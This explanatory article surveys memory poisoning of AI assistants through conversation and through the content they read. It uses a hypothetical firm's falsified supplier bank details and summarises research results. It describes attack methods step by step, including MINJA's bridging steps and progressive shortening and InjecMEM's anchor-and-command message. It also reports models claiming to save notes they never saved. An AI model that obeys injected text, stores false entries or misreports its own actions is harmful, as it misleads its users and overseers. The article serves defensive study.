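# How an AI assistant's memory is poisoned: through conversation and through the content it reads

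## What assistant memory is and what it means to poison it

An AI assistant combines a large language model with software that selects the text the model receives. The model turns that text into more text, or into actions such as sending an email. Many assistants also have a persistent memory, meaning information that the assistant stores outside the model and can use in later sessions. A session is one conversation or one run of a task. Each stored item, such as a fact, a preference, a summary or a procedure, is a memory entry.

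Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store a false or unauthorised entry that affects later sessions. The entry can come from what someone in the user role says to the assistant (the conversation route) or from a document, email, webpage or tool result that the assistant reads while doing a task (the content route).

Suppose a joinery firm of eight people uses an assistant to read its email, keep notes on customers and suppliers, and draft payments for the bookkeeper to approve. The firm buys timber from the same supplier every month. One morning the assistant stores a false note saying the supplier has a new bank account. The account belongs to a fraudster. Three weeks later the bookkeeper asks for the month's payments, and the assistant drafts the supplier's payment with the fraudster's account number. The fraudster takes no part in this second session, and the bookkeeper's request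 is ordinary.

Researchers now test assistants for delayed effects like the one at the hypothetical firm. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 attack tasks in settings that include email and banking. In 66 of them, the assistant reads the hostile text in one session and the harm comes in a later one.

### What the store holds

A language model by itself keeps nothing between sessions. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, treat memory as the part that lets a system adapt when its model's weights cannot change quickly. During a session the model works from its context window, the text it can process at one time. A bigger window improves recall within the session, but Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey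 on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that its contents do not automatically carry over to the next one, so something outside the model has to save them.

Products differ in what they save. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources for ChatGPT's memory. A saved memory is stored separately from the chat that produced it, so it may remain after the user deletes the chat. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, uses two sets of note files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The user writes one set, which holds instructions and rules, and the model writes the other, which holds build commands, debugging notes and preferences it learns while working.

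Researchers also sort entries by content. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, separates episodic memory (records of particular events), semantic memory (general facts drawn from them) and procedural memory (reusable ways of doing a task). In Du's example of a customer-support assistant, each return request is an episode. After hundreds of them, the assistant may store the general rule that customers who report damage within seven days qualify for express replacement, which is semantic memory. A stored script for processing the return is procedural memory.

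At the joinery firm, an episode might read "paid the March timber invoice", a fact might give the supplier's account number, and a procedure might list the steps for drafting any payment, including a phone call to confirm new bank details. A false account number misdirects payments to one supplier, while a procedure missing the phone call weakens the check on payments to every supplier. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it directly governs what the assistant does, whereas a fact only informs it.

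Most of these stores hold text that a person can open and read. Lin and colleagues describe one exception, MemT-1.0, whose updates modify a matrix of numbers while the trained parameters stay fixed. An auditor cannot simply look up the supplier's account number in that matrix.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, reduce the working of memory to two formulas. The first describes the session in which the assistant writes an entry:

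M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the set of entries in the store before the writing step. U is the user's input, which consists of the query, q, and any document or other material that comes with it, d. W is the writing step, which takes U and M and returns the entries to add. ∪ joins these entries to M, and M′ is the resulting store.

The second formula describes a later session:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input, R is the step that retrieves entries from the store, and G is the step in which the model generates the response, y.

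In the supplier case, q might be a request to summarise the morning's post and d an email announcing new bank details. W adds the false entry. Three weeks later, U′ is the request for the month's payments, R picks out the entry because it concerns a supplier, and G produces a draft with the wrong account number. The email is not in U′, and only M′ connects the two sessions.

In this notation, the false claim is in q on the conversation route and in d on the content route. W takes q and d together, and the formula does not require it to record which of them an entry came from.

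An attack must succeed at all three steps, and each has its own success rate. The write rate is the share of attempts that put the false entry into memory. The retrieval rate is most commonly defined as the share of those stored entries that are later returned to the model's context. The use rate is the share of those retrieved entries that the model acts on. The product of the three rates is the end-to-end rate, the share of all attempts that change the model's behaviour in a later session.

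Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, and their e-commerce tests show why one number is not enough. With GLM-5.1, the write rate was only 37.0%, but 93.3% of the stored entries were retrieved and the model acted on all of them, for an end-to-end rate of 34.6%. Llama-3.1-8B had a write rate of 96.3% but acted on only 39.6% of the retrieved entries, and its end-to-end rate was lower, at 28.4%. Papers also use "attack success rate" for different steps. Dash and colleagues count a successful write, while Xu and colleagues count the later harm.

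One simplification in the formulas is the union, which can only add to memory. Du stresses that updating a memory also involves summarising, removing duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting. In the supplier example, an assistant that resolves contradictions in favour of the newest information may delete the true account number when it stores the false one, and the bookkeeper would then have nothing in the store to compare it with.

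Retrieval can happen without a search. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own notes into every session, whatever the task, while ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response. Xie and colleagues distinguish the information that survives a session from the portion of it that later reaches the model, because an entry that never reaches the model has no effect.

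### Tool calls and memory managers

W can take two forms, and Pulipaka and colleagues test both. In one, the model that talks to the user also writes to memory by calling a tool. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a version for developers. The model issues a request to create, edit or delete a file in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries out the request on storage the developer controls. In the joinery firm's case, the write would appear as a separate step containing the text of the new note, and the application could refuse it.

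The other form uses a memory manager, a separate program or model that reads the conversation and decides what to store. Mem0, a widely used memory system, works this way. The assistant's own model might only summarise the supplier's email correctly, but the manager then extracts from the exchange the "fact" that the supplier has a new account. Pulipaka and colleagues note that such managers run asynchronously, so the hostile text is already in the pipeline before the manager starts writing to memory, and a defence cannot intervene during the conversation.

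According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, when ChatGPT's saved memories launched in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and usually on a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it made that process the basis of a new memory system. Products differ widely in what triggers them to save a memory, but they have generally moved away from relying on explicit user requests.

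### How memory poisoning differs from neighbouring attacks

Training-data poisoning is an older concern, in which an attacker plants material in the data a developer uses to train a model. Training carries the effect into the model's weights, where it can reach everyone who uses the model. Memory poisoning does not change the weights. The false bank details affect only the joinery firm, even if thousands of other firms use the same model. The two kinds of poisoning can overlap when a company also trains on its users' chats. OpenAI has a separate setting for personal accounts that allows it to use both chats and remembered information to improve its models.

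Prompt injection is closer to memory poisoning. It uses adversarial instructions to divert the model from its proper task. In direct prompt injection the instructions are in the user's message, and in indirect prompt injection they are in outside content such as a webpage or email. Researchers have mostly studied attacks that begin and end in one session. According to Dash and colleagues, the difference is that an ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's context, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write to memory.

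Xie and colleagues argue that the path an injection takes is independent of how long its influence lasts. This gives a two-by-two grid, shown here with the supplier as the example.

| | Influence ends with the session | Influence reaches later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** (user's message) | Someone at the keyboard instructs the assistant to ignore the firm's payment rules, and it drafts an improper payment on the spot | Someone at the keyboard instructs the assistant to use a new account for the supplier from now on, and a draft weeks later uses it |
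| **Indirect** (outside content) | An invoice contains a concealed instruction, and the assistant drafts a payment to the fraudster while processing it | An email contains an instruction to record the new account, and a draft weeks later uses it |

They call the right-hand column cross-session stored prompt injection, after a type of web attack. The benchmark *MemHarmBench* (2026) covers both cells in that column, testing direct and indirect injections against two agent systems. It measures separately whether the saved memory retains the injection and whether the injection later takes effect.

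Memory poisoning only partly overlaps with that column. The column covers all lasting state, including work files and databases. It also presupposes an injected instruction, which memory poisoning doesn't need. In the test data of *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a user has 20 Spotify playlists and the poisoned entry gives the number as 15. The entry contains no command or disguise, so a filter could catch it only if it already had the right number. A false notice of new bank details is similarly hard to filter, because honest suppliers send such notices too.

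A memory entry can be accurate and still count as poisoned. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help-desk agent investigating a login failure for a user named Bob. A log entry from a phishing address claims that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and then records in memory that he has them, which is now true. In later sessions, the agent gives Bob's requests extra trust because of that record. The problem is that the stranger's log entry lacked authority, which is the right to set rules for the assistant's future behaviour, as distinct from supplying information.

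### Who can be behind a false entry

Most memory poisoning does not require direct access to the memory store, although some studies assume an attacker who can edit it. Three kinds of people can poison memory without that access.

The account's owner can put a false claim into the assistant's memory without meaning any harm. The joiner may have misheard the supplier on the phone, or may be passing on a fraudster's story in good faith. The assistant can make the error worse when it saves the claim, for example by turning "I think they may have changed banks" into "supplier has changed banks". In a test by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers examined its effect in a fresh one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the assistants relied on it less once the researchers edited the notes. Security researchers usually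 reserve the word "poisoning" for deliberate attacks, but an honest mistake also makes the bookkeeper's draft wrong.

Other people may also be able to talk to the assistant. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants in services such as Slack and Discord that extract facts from a shared conversation into a shared store. Anyone in the channel, such as a temporary contractor, could mention the supplier's "new" account, and the assistant might use that account when it next works for the bookkeeper. Giving each user a separate memory prevents this, in which case the attacker in *MemPoison* uses outside content instead.

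Someone who writes content that the assistant reads needs no access to the conversation. The attacker Pulipaka and colleagues study cannot see the model's instructions, the memory store or the later session, and controls only the material in d. Dash and colleagues make similar assumptions, and explicitly exclude attackers who can act as users or who share a memory store with them. Much of the research on the content route therefore doesn't cover the contractor in the channel.

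*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, describes an example involving Claude Code that its finders named MemoryTrap. A developer copied a code repository, let the assistant help with it and approved installing a dependency, all routine steps. Hostile content in the repository entered the assistant's persistent memory and global configuration, and later influenced sessions in other projects.

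## How text becomes a stored memory

Before a false account number can mislead the bookkeeper, the assistant has to store it. Dash and colleagues identify four write channels through which this happens, and describe each by what triggers the write and what determines the entry's content. Only one channel is direct, meaning that an instruction dictates the content the assistant stores. In an inferred write, the model selects what to keep and puts it in its own words.

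### The four write channels

The direct channel is an explicit instruction to remember something. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its notes in plain text files, writes a note when the user asks for one. On the conversation route, a fraudster on the phone fools the bookkeeper, who then tells the assistant to remember that the timber supplier has a new account. The entry is false, but the feature has worked as designed because the instruction came from the real user. On the content route, the fraudster puts the instruction in an email. The bookkeeper asks only for a summary of the mail, but the model saves the false entry because it follows the instruction as if the bookkeeper had typed it.

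An instruction doesn't always produce a memory entry. HERMES, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, saves a note only when the model calls a memory tool, and Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* warns that small models often say they saved a note when they didn't. Anyone measuring a write rate therefore has to check the memory store rather than the assistant's reply.

The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model, can include a standing policy on what kinds of information to save. The model then saves entries without being asked. Any incoming text can trigger a write, and the model decides whether the text qualifies and how to phrase the entry. Under the OpenClaw version that Dash and colleagues cite, the model was to save relevant or important information. HERMES saves preferences, facts about its environment, corrections, conventions and completed work.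 If the bookkeeper mentions the supplier's new bank while asking about a delivery, the model might save that as a fact about the supplier, although Nous Research advises users not to count on this for passing remarks. An email that simply gives notice of new bank details can lead the model to store the same entry. The email doesn't have to tell the model to remember them, because a supplier's account number is obviously relevant to a firm that pays the supplier every month.

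The model can add its own error when it words the memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an onboarding PDF in which an attacker has planted a temporary payment procedure that expires on 30 June. An assistant reviews the PDF in May and stores the procedure as the supplier's preference, but leaves out the expiry date. In July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

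Text can also enter memory when a session runs long. As the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software has a model condense the earlier turns into a summary, a step known as compaction. Some assistants also save to persistent memory at that point or when the session ends. A limit in the software then triggers the write, while the compaction prompt and the model's judgment of what matters determine its content. OpenClaw, according to its *Memory overview*, runs a silent turn just before compaction that reminds the model to save important context to a file.

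At the joinery firm, the bookkeeper's remark about the new bank could be forty messages old when the model writes the summary, and the summary could leave out the "I think". The same summary could include the claim from the fraudster's email alongside genuine supplier news. The fraudster can make this more likely by repeating the claim, since the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, and by making the email long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context.

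*Compaction Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives one reason this channel is hard to guard. A developer can add a check at the point where a memory manager chooses what to store, but a summariser has to process the whole context, and its summary loses track of where each part came from. Agents compact every long session, so those with no memory feature have the problem too, although their summaries may last only as long as the session.

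The remaining channel turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. It is triggered by how the task went, not by any particular piece of text. HERMES calls these procedures skills. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent usually writes one when it has worked out a multi-step workflow worth repeating, when it has found a way past errors, or when the user has corrected its approach. The model decides which steps are reusable and writes them up, by default without asking for approval. If the bookkeeper tells the assistant to skip the confirmation call for the timber supplier, the assistant may write a skill for paying suppliers that omits the call. On the content route, an attachment might set out new payment steps that take the account number from the latest email. The assistant follows the steps without errors and saves them as a skill.

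An attacker can lead the agent to write the bad rule itself. In one set-up in *SkillPoison* (2026), the attacker influences only the experiences the agent learns from, and never writes to memory, edits a skill or inserts a ready-made rule. When the agent summarises those experiences, it over-generalises if it keeps a lesson but drops the conditions under which the lesson held. At the joinery firm, a few honest cases in which the bookkeeper skipped the call for a change of delivery address could produce a skill that omits the call for a change of bank details.

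### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues trace the danger in these channels to nine weaknesses, which they group by where each one arises.

| Where it arises | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No firm boundary between instructions and data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | Loses track of which source a claim came from | Standing policy, summary |
| Prompt | Vague policy on what to save | Standing policy |
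| Prompt | Compaction prompt doesn't separate trusted from untrusted sources | Summary |
| Architecture | No check between the decision to write and the store | Explicit instruction, standing policy, summary |
| Architecture | All sources share one context | Explicit instruction, standing policy, summary |
| Architecture | Outside text can bring on compaction through its length | Summary |
| Architecture | No check on new procedures | Finished task |
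| Architecture | Revisions build on a poisoned procedure | Finished task |

A developer can rewrite a vague prompt or add a check before anything is saved to memory. Only agents that revise their own skills amplify a poisoned procedure. Each time the procedure runs without error, the agent treats all its steps as validated and builds the next version around them. The two model weaknesses are more basic because they remain whatever the prompt contains.

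A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the bookkeeper's request, the supplier's email and old memory entries. Software inserts markers to show the role of each part, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has to learn to follow them. Nothing in the model's structure prevents it from carrying out a command it finds in an email, so the fraudster's email can use a channel that the designers built for the bookkeeper.

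Losing track of who made a claim matters even when the text contains no command. When a context contains several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which one made a claim, so it may trust a stranger's statement as much as the user's. A stranger can write in an email that the user wants fewer security checks, and the assistant may store this as the user's own preference.

Compaction makes the confusion worse. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the software inserted the model-written summary as a user message. Text from an email can therefore reach the model as part of a user message.

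They then measured the effect on a safeguard that reads the user's request and works out which payments the agent may make. In one test, the user had stated the account for the rent, and a notice from an attacker gave a different account as plain data. The user then asked the agent to pay. When the safeguard worked from a leading model's summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the rules and 59% when another did. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words. The leading models usually flagged injected commands in their summaries but rarely flagged false data.

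A better summariser would not necessarily help. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any program that sees text without a reliable record of who wrote it:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Suppose the program reads a notice and decides whether to accept the account number in it. It accepts with probability p_L when a legitimate source wrote the notice and p_A when an attacker did. P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the program reads in those two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. If the distance is 0.1, a program that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the supplier's usual format with a plausible number, and nothing else in the context differs, the distance is 0 and the program accepts genuine and forged notices equally often.

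The theorem is about permission to act, but its proof doesn't depend on anything specific to payments, so the same limit applies to deciding whether to store an entry. Injected commands are easier to tell apart from genuine text, because a genuine supplier has no reason to include instructions for an AI model in its bank notices.

### Visible commands and plain facts

Dash and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of payload, the adversarial part of a text. A strong-signal payload contains a pattern that a classifier could find in the raw input, such as the verb "remember", a mention of memory, a statement of the user's preferences or a phrase like "from now on". A weak-signal payload has no such pattern, and the assistant stores it because it resembles the facts, policies or past successes that the assistant normally keeps.

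They define six types of attack and count three as strong-signal: an explicit command, a command that takes effect when the user says "yes", and a claim repeated in several wordings so that a summary will include it. The weak-signal types are a plain false fact, a false precedent (an invented record of a past task, formatted like the agent's own notes) and a task designed to leave a bad procedure in the agent's memory. In the supplier case, the notice of new bank details would be a false fact, and a false precedent might be a log showing that last quarter's payment went to the fraudster's account.

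Repetition doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because each repeated sentence may look like an ordinary fact and the pattern appears only when someone compares them. Some versions in the test data hide the repeated claim in policy lines and footnotes.

The distinction matters in practice because many defences look for commands, and the prompt-injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught strong-signal payloads more often than weak-signal ones. The distinction is much less useful on the conversation route. When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to remember an account number, the request contains the same words as a strong-signal payload, so a filter that blocked those words would also stop the assistant from saving what users ask it to remember.

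### What the attack tests found

To measure the attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. It has 600 cases for each attack type except the bad procedure, which has 240. The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote the cases from templates covering files, email, calendars, Slack, web browsing, scripts and skills. The researchers ran both OpenClaw and HERMES with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and kept each system's default prompts and memory settings.

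In each case the agent receives an ordinary task along with material that contains the payload. Afterwards a judge model checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then puts a related request to the agent, and the judge checks whether the response follows the stored instruction. The paper reports two rates. Its ASR (attack success rate) is the write rate, and its RSR (retrieval success rate) covers what happens after the write:

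RSR = cases in which the entry changes later behaviour ÷ cases with the false entry in memory

An entry that reaches the model and has no effect doesn't count, so the RSR combines retrieval and use.

| Attack type | Signal | OpenClaw, write rate | OpenClaw, later effect (RSR) | HERMES, write rate | HERMES, later effect (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
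| Command awaiting a "yes" | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plain false fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Bad procedure | Weak | not tested | not tested | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The study excludes attackers who speak as users, so all these rates are for the content route. A high write rate for explicit commands is therefore evidence only about commands in documents and emails.

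OpenClaw has no result for bad procedures because the version in the study could not turn tasks into skills. Across the five attack types tested on both agents, HERMES had an average write rate of 68.33%, about twice OpenClaw's.

The plain false fact is the closest match to an email with new bank details, and HERMES stored it almost eight times as often as OpenClaw did. Multiplying the write rate by the RSR gives the end-to-end rate, the share of attempts that change the assistant's later behaviour. This was about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw.

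On HERMES, the explicit command had the lowest write rate of the six types, well below the plain false fact. The test's format may be one reason. In the email, Slack and web cases, the benchmark supplies the outside text as a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted data. That warning may protect against commands more than against statements. A deployed assistant would fetch the text through a tool, perhaps with no warning, so its write rates may differ.

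### Why the two agents differed

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap in write rates mainly to policy. HERMES saves freely, while OpenClaw is more selective. A permissive policy helps weak-signal payloads most, since they depend on the model judging that something is worth saving. The results fit this account. On OpenClaw, strong-signal attacks averaged 43.75% and weak-signal ones 20.00%, while on HERMES the two averages were within three percentage points.

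They also point to a low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters in HERMES, which hostile text could easily reach. Nous Research's current documentation gives 2,200 characters as the maximum size of the agent's notes file, not as a limit on the conversation. If a new note would exceed that limit, the agent has to shorten or remove old notes. Unless the tested version worked differently, this limit doesn't explain why summaries of the conversation picked up repeated claims so often.

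How each agent loads its memory helps explain what happened after the write. HERMES copies its notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is in the model's context whatever the user asks. The researchers report that OpenClaw retrieved memory only when the model searched for it. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the long-term memory file loads at the start of a session if its recorded origin is acceptable, but the model generally has to search for older daily notes. The later effect of a false entry would then depend on which file it was written to.

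The gap may also owe something to the model. Chen and colleagues tested the same two agents with three other models and 310 cases, some of which deliver the false content through the user's messages. With each agent's built-in memory, their write rates were:

| Model | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.13% | 92.26% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.81% | 59.35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.42% | 81.94% |

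OpenClaw stored more than HERMES with two of the three models. This doesn't directly replicate MPBench, because the cases differ and the agents' versions may too. Still, we can't safely assume that OpenClaw is generally the more cautious agent.

Both products now have checks relevant to these results. HERMES scans new entries for signs of injection and credential theft. This suits strong-signal payloads, but a plausible account number shows few of these signs. According to its *Memory architecture*, OpenClaw goes further by recording where each piece of indexed memory came from and keeping material from untrusted sources out of the background process that updates long-term memory. OpenClaw does not claim that this makes it immune to poisoning, and acknowledges that a tool with access to the files can still write to them directly.

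## Poisoning through conversation

When memory is poisoned through conversation, the false claim arrives in the same kind of message the owner uses to give instructions. Four different people could be typing that message, and a login check is a real obstacle to only one of them.

| Who types the false claim | At the joinery firm | Does a login check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with brief access to the owner's account | A visitor uses the bookkeeper's unlocked laptop | Sometimes, if the check continues during the session |
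| One user among many whose chats feed a shared memory | Another client of an accounting service whose assistant learns from all its clients | No, because the attacker has a genuine account |
| A participant in a group channel | A temporary contractor posts in the firm's Slack channel | No, though it can show who posted |
| The owner | The joiner passes on the supplier's "new" account number | No |

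### Brief access to someone's account

*Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who has brief access to someone else's chatbot. The target was BlenderBot 2, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot's summarising model read each message separately and wrote either a short memory or nothing. It had been trained on chats in which people discussed their lives and tastes, so it mostly saved personal remarks.

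That preference was easy to exploit. When the researchers fed the summariser 7,178 tweets and headlines about COVID-19, it wrote a memory for only 5.27% of them. When they put an unrelated remark about ice cream before each one, the figure rose to 93.22%. They then paired each of ten personal remarks with each of 15 false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. The memory included the false claim in 114 of the 150 pairs (76%).

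To test whether the misinformation would resurface later, the researchers planted each claim five times, because BlenderBot 2 retrieves the five most relevant memories. Small talk then added another 60 to 70 memories before they asked about the topic. The chatbot repeated the misinformation in 59.4% of its responses, compared with 13.3% when nobody had planted it. A claim planted only once would probably be repeated less often.

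The wording of the question also mattered. An open question about Area 51 brought out the false memory 84% of the time, while asking directly whether it contains aliens did so only 4% of the time. The bookkeeper's request for the month's payments is like the open question because it doesn't prompt the assistant to check the account number.

BlenderBot 3, the next version, did not repeat these claims, probably because of a filter for sensitive topics. The researchers still got it to remember new falsehoods that no blocklist was likely to contain. A blocklist would be just as unlikely to contain a supplier's false account number. The researchers also suggest checking throughout a session, for example by typing behaviour, that the registered user is still the one typing. They accept that this would not stop owners from poisoning their own chatbots and would not work for a memory shared between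 users.

Microsoft's Tay is an earlier and better-known case of users corrupting a chatbot. Microsoft took Tay off Twitter in March 2016, within a day of its launch, after it posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some of the posts required no learning, because Tay would repeat a user's words on request. Microsoft promoted Tay as getting smarter the more people talked to it, but has not published a detailed account of how that worked. Tay is weak evidence about memory poisoning because it is not publicly known to have had a memory like BlenderBot 2's, which stored separate sentences in a list that researchers could read and erase.

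### MINJA and shared memory

An attacker using their own account can harm other people only if the assistant carries information from one user to another. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack designed for that situation. The agents it targets save each finished task as a record of the request and the model's reasoning. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records, and the model uses them as worked examples.

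In one of their tests, a hospital agent looks up patient data. The attacker wants a request about patient A to return the data of patient B. The attacker can send requests but can't edit the records, and an ordinary request about A gives the model no reason to look up B. MINJA supplies the reason and then gradually removes it from view:

1. The attacker chooses *bridging steps*, a short piece of reasoning that makes the switch seem logical, such as the claim that A's data is now under B's identifier. The steps don't mention any particular question, so they fit every request about A.
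2. The attacker sends an ordinary request about A and attaches an *indication prompt*, a few sentences that lead the model to write the bridging steps itself. The model then looks up B, and the agent saves the request and the reasoning together.
3. The attacker sends the request again with part of the indication prompt missing. The agent retrieves the earlier record, and the model copies its reasoning even though the request now explains less. This *progressive shortening* continues until only the ordinary request is left.

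The last record pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B. A doctor's question about A closely resembles the one in the record, so the agent is likely to retrieve that record. A filter that reads only the final request will find nothing wrong, because the false link is in the agent's reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. The write rate is the share of attack requests for which the agent produced the attacker's reasoning. Later success is the share of new requests about the victim, made after the attacker had finished, for which the agent produced that reasoning.

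| Agent | What the attack swaps | Model | Write rate | Later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent (health records) | Patient identifiers | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent (health records) | Medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP (online shopping) | Products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP (online shopping) | Products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question-answering agent | Multiple-choice answers | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
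| Question-answering agent | Multiple-choice answers | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models. GPT-4o was no safer than GPT-4 in these tests, and it was easier to attack on the shopping task.

It is less clear how many real assistants share memory in this way. Dong and colleagues call the design common in agent frameworks. They give ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of users sharing saved memories, but it doesn't fit, because that setting concerns training and doesn't put one user's memory entries into another user's context.

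Sharing makes more sense inside one organisation, such as a hospital where many staff ask about the same patients. Developers are also working on memory shared between users. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), pools reusable experience and keeps it separate from each user's preferences. This separation protects privacy better than pooling everything, but it might not stop MINJA, because a note on where to find a patient's data looks like reusable experience.

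If each user has a separate memory, the attacker needs to take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. The joinery firm's assistant would therefore be safe from a stranger using MINJA from their own account, but not from someone at the firm whose chats feed the same memory.

### Stores that already hold honest records

MINJA's main tests favored the attacker. For the health-record and shopping agents, the attacker sent 15 requests, each in several progressively shorter versions, while other users sent 50. None of those 50 concerned the victim, so the agent's memory held few or no relevant genuine records to retrieve instead of the false ones.

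Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest requests from 25 to 100. Across that range, the attack's later success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient identifiers but stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. They suggest that the false record stands out less among requests about patients because those requests are short and alike.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked a health-record agent, first with an empty memory store and then with one that already held six honest records, two of them about the victim. The rate at which the attack later succeeded fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. It rose again to 38% and 27.27%, respectively, when the agent retrieved ten records per request instead of three and the attacker sent four poisoned requests instead of two.

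This is a small test, with one pair of patients and far fewer attack messages than in the original study. The agent also compared requests by counting the single-character edits between them, where Dong and colleagues mostly compared them by meaning. Still, the test suggests that the relevance of a store's records protects it more than their number. Six records made a large difference when two were about the right patient, while in the original study 100 unrelated requests barely affected two of the three tasks.

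*MemPoison*, by Hongtao Wang and colleagues, tested MINJA in much larger stores, each with 2,000 benign entries and one poisoned entry. (A different paper, from July 2026, is also called *MemPoison*.) When the store kept text unchanged, MINJA later succeeded in 6% to 45% of cases, depending on the agent. With three memory systems that extract and rewrite what they save, it succeeded in 1% to 26%. Using only one poisoned entry puts MINJA at a disadvantage, because it relies on planting many.

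The entry also affected questions the attacker wasn't targeting. In one agent with the plain store, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 46%, because unrelated questions retrieved the false record. A drop that large would make the attack easier to notice. Dong and colleagues had found average drops of less than two percentage points on three of their four datasets.

Competition from legitimate memories also affects poisoning by routes other than conversation. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, filled several memory systems with harmless conversation histories before attacking them. This made the false entries less effective in every system, mainly because they had to compete with more memories at retrieval. The systems still stored the false entries easily, with a write rate of 97.58% on one of them, A-MEM.

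At the joinery firm, months of payments to the timber supplier would give its true account number some protection, while the number of a supplier who joined last week would have almost none. The protection disappears if the assistant deletes the true number when it saves the false one.

### One message, and a memory that rewrites

MINJA needs many messages. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the attack to a single message, which a visitor could send in a minute at the bookkeeper's laptop. The message has two parts, an *anchor* and a *command*. The anchor is full of words people use when discussing a topic such as health, so the assistant tends to retrieve the entry when it is later asked about that topic. Once the entry is in the model's context, the command makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer.

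The attacker can't predict which other memories will surround the command or where in the prompt it will appear, so the researchers used a computer search to find a string of text that worked on average across many simulated prompts and positions. The search requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model.

Most tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with two memory systems. Retrieval and end-to-end rates here are shares of later questions on the target topic.

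| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Use rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

Three older ways of writing the command scored zero on MemoryOS, even though it often retrieved the entry. The new attack weakened over time. For finance questions, the retrieval rate was 52.4% on the first question after the attack and 30.2% across the first 50. The researchers added only conversations on other topics during that period, so the rate might have fallen faster if the user had kept discussing finance.

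The command is also fragile. A command tuned on the 7-billion-parameter model had no effect on the 3- and 14-billion versions. Tuning it on two sizes together raised the use rate on the largest to 64.2%, but commands rarely worked on a different family of models. Tian and colleagues designed the attack mainly for systems that store the original text, and a memory manager that rewrites the message could destroy the command.

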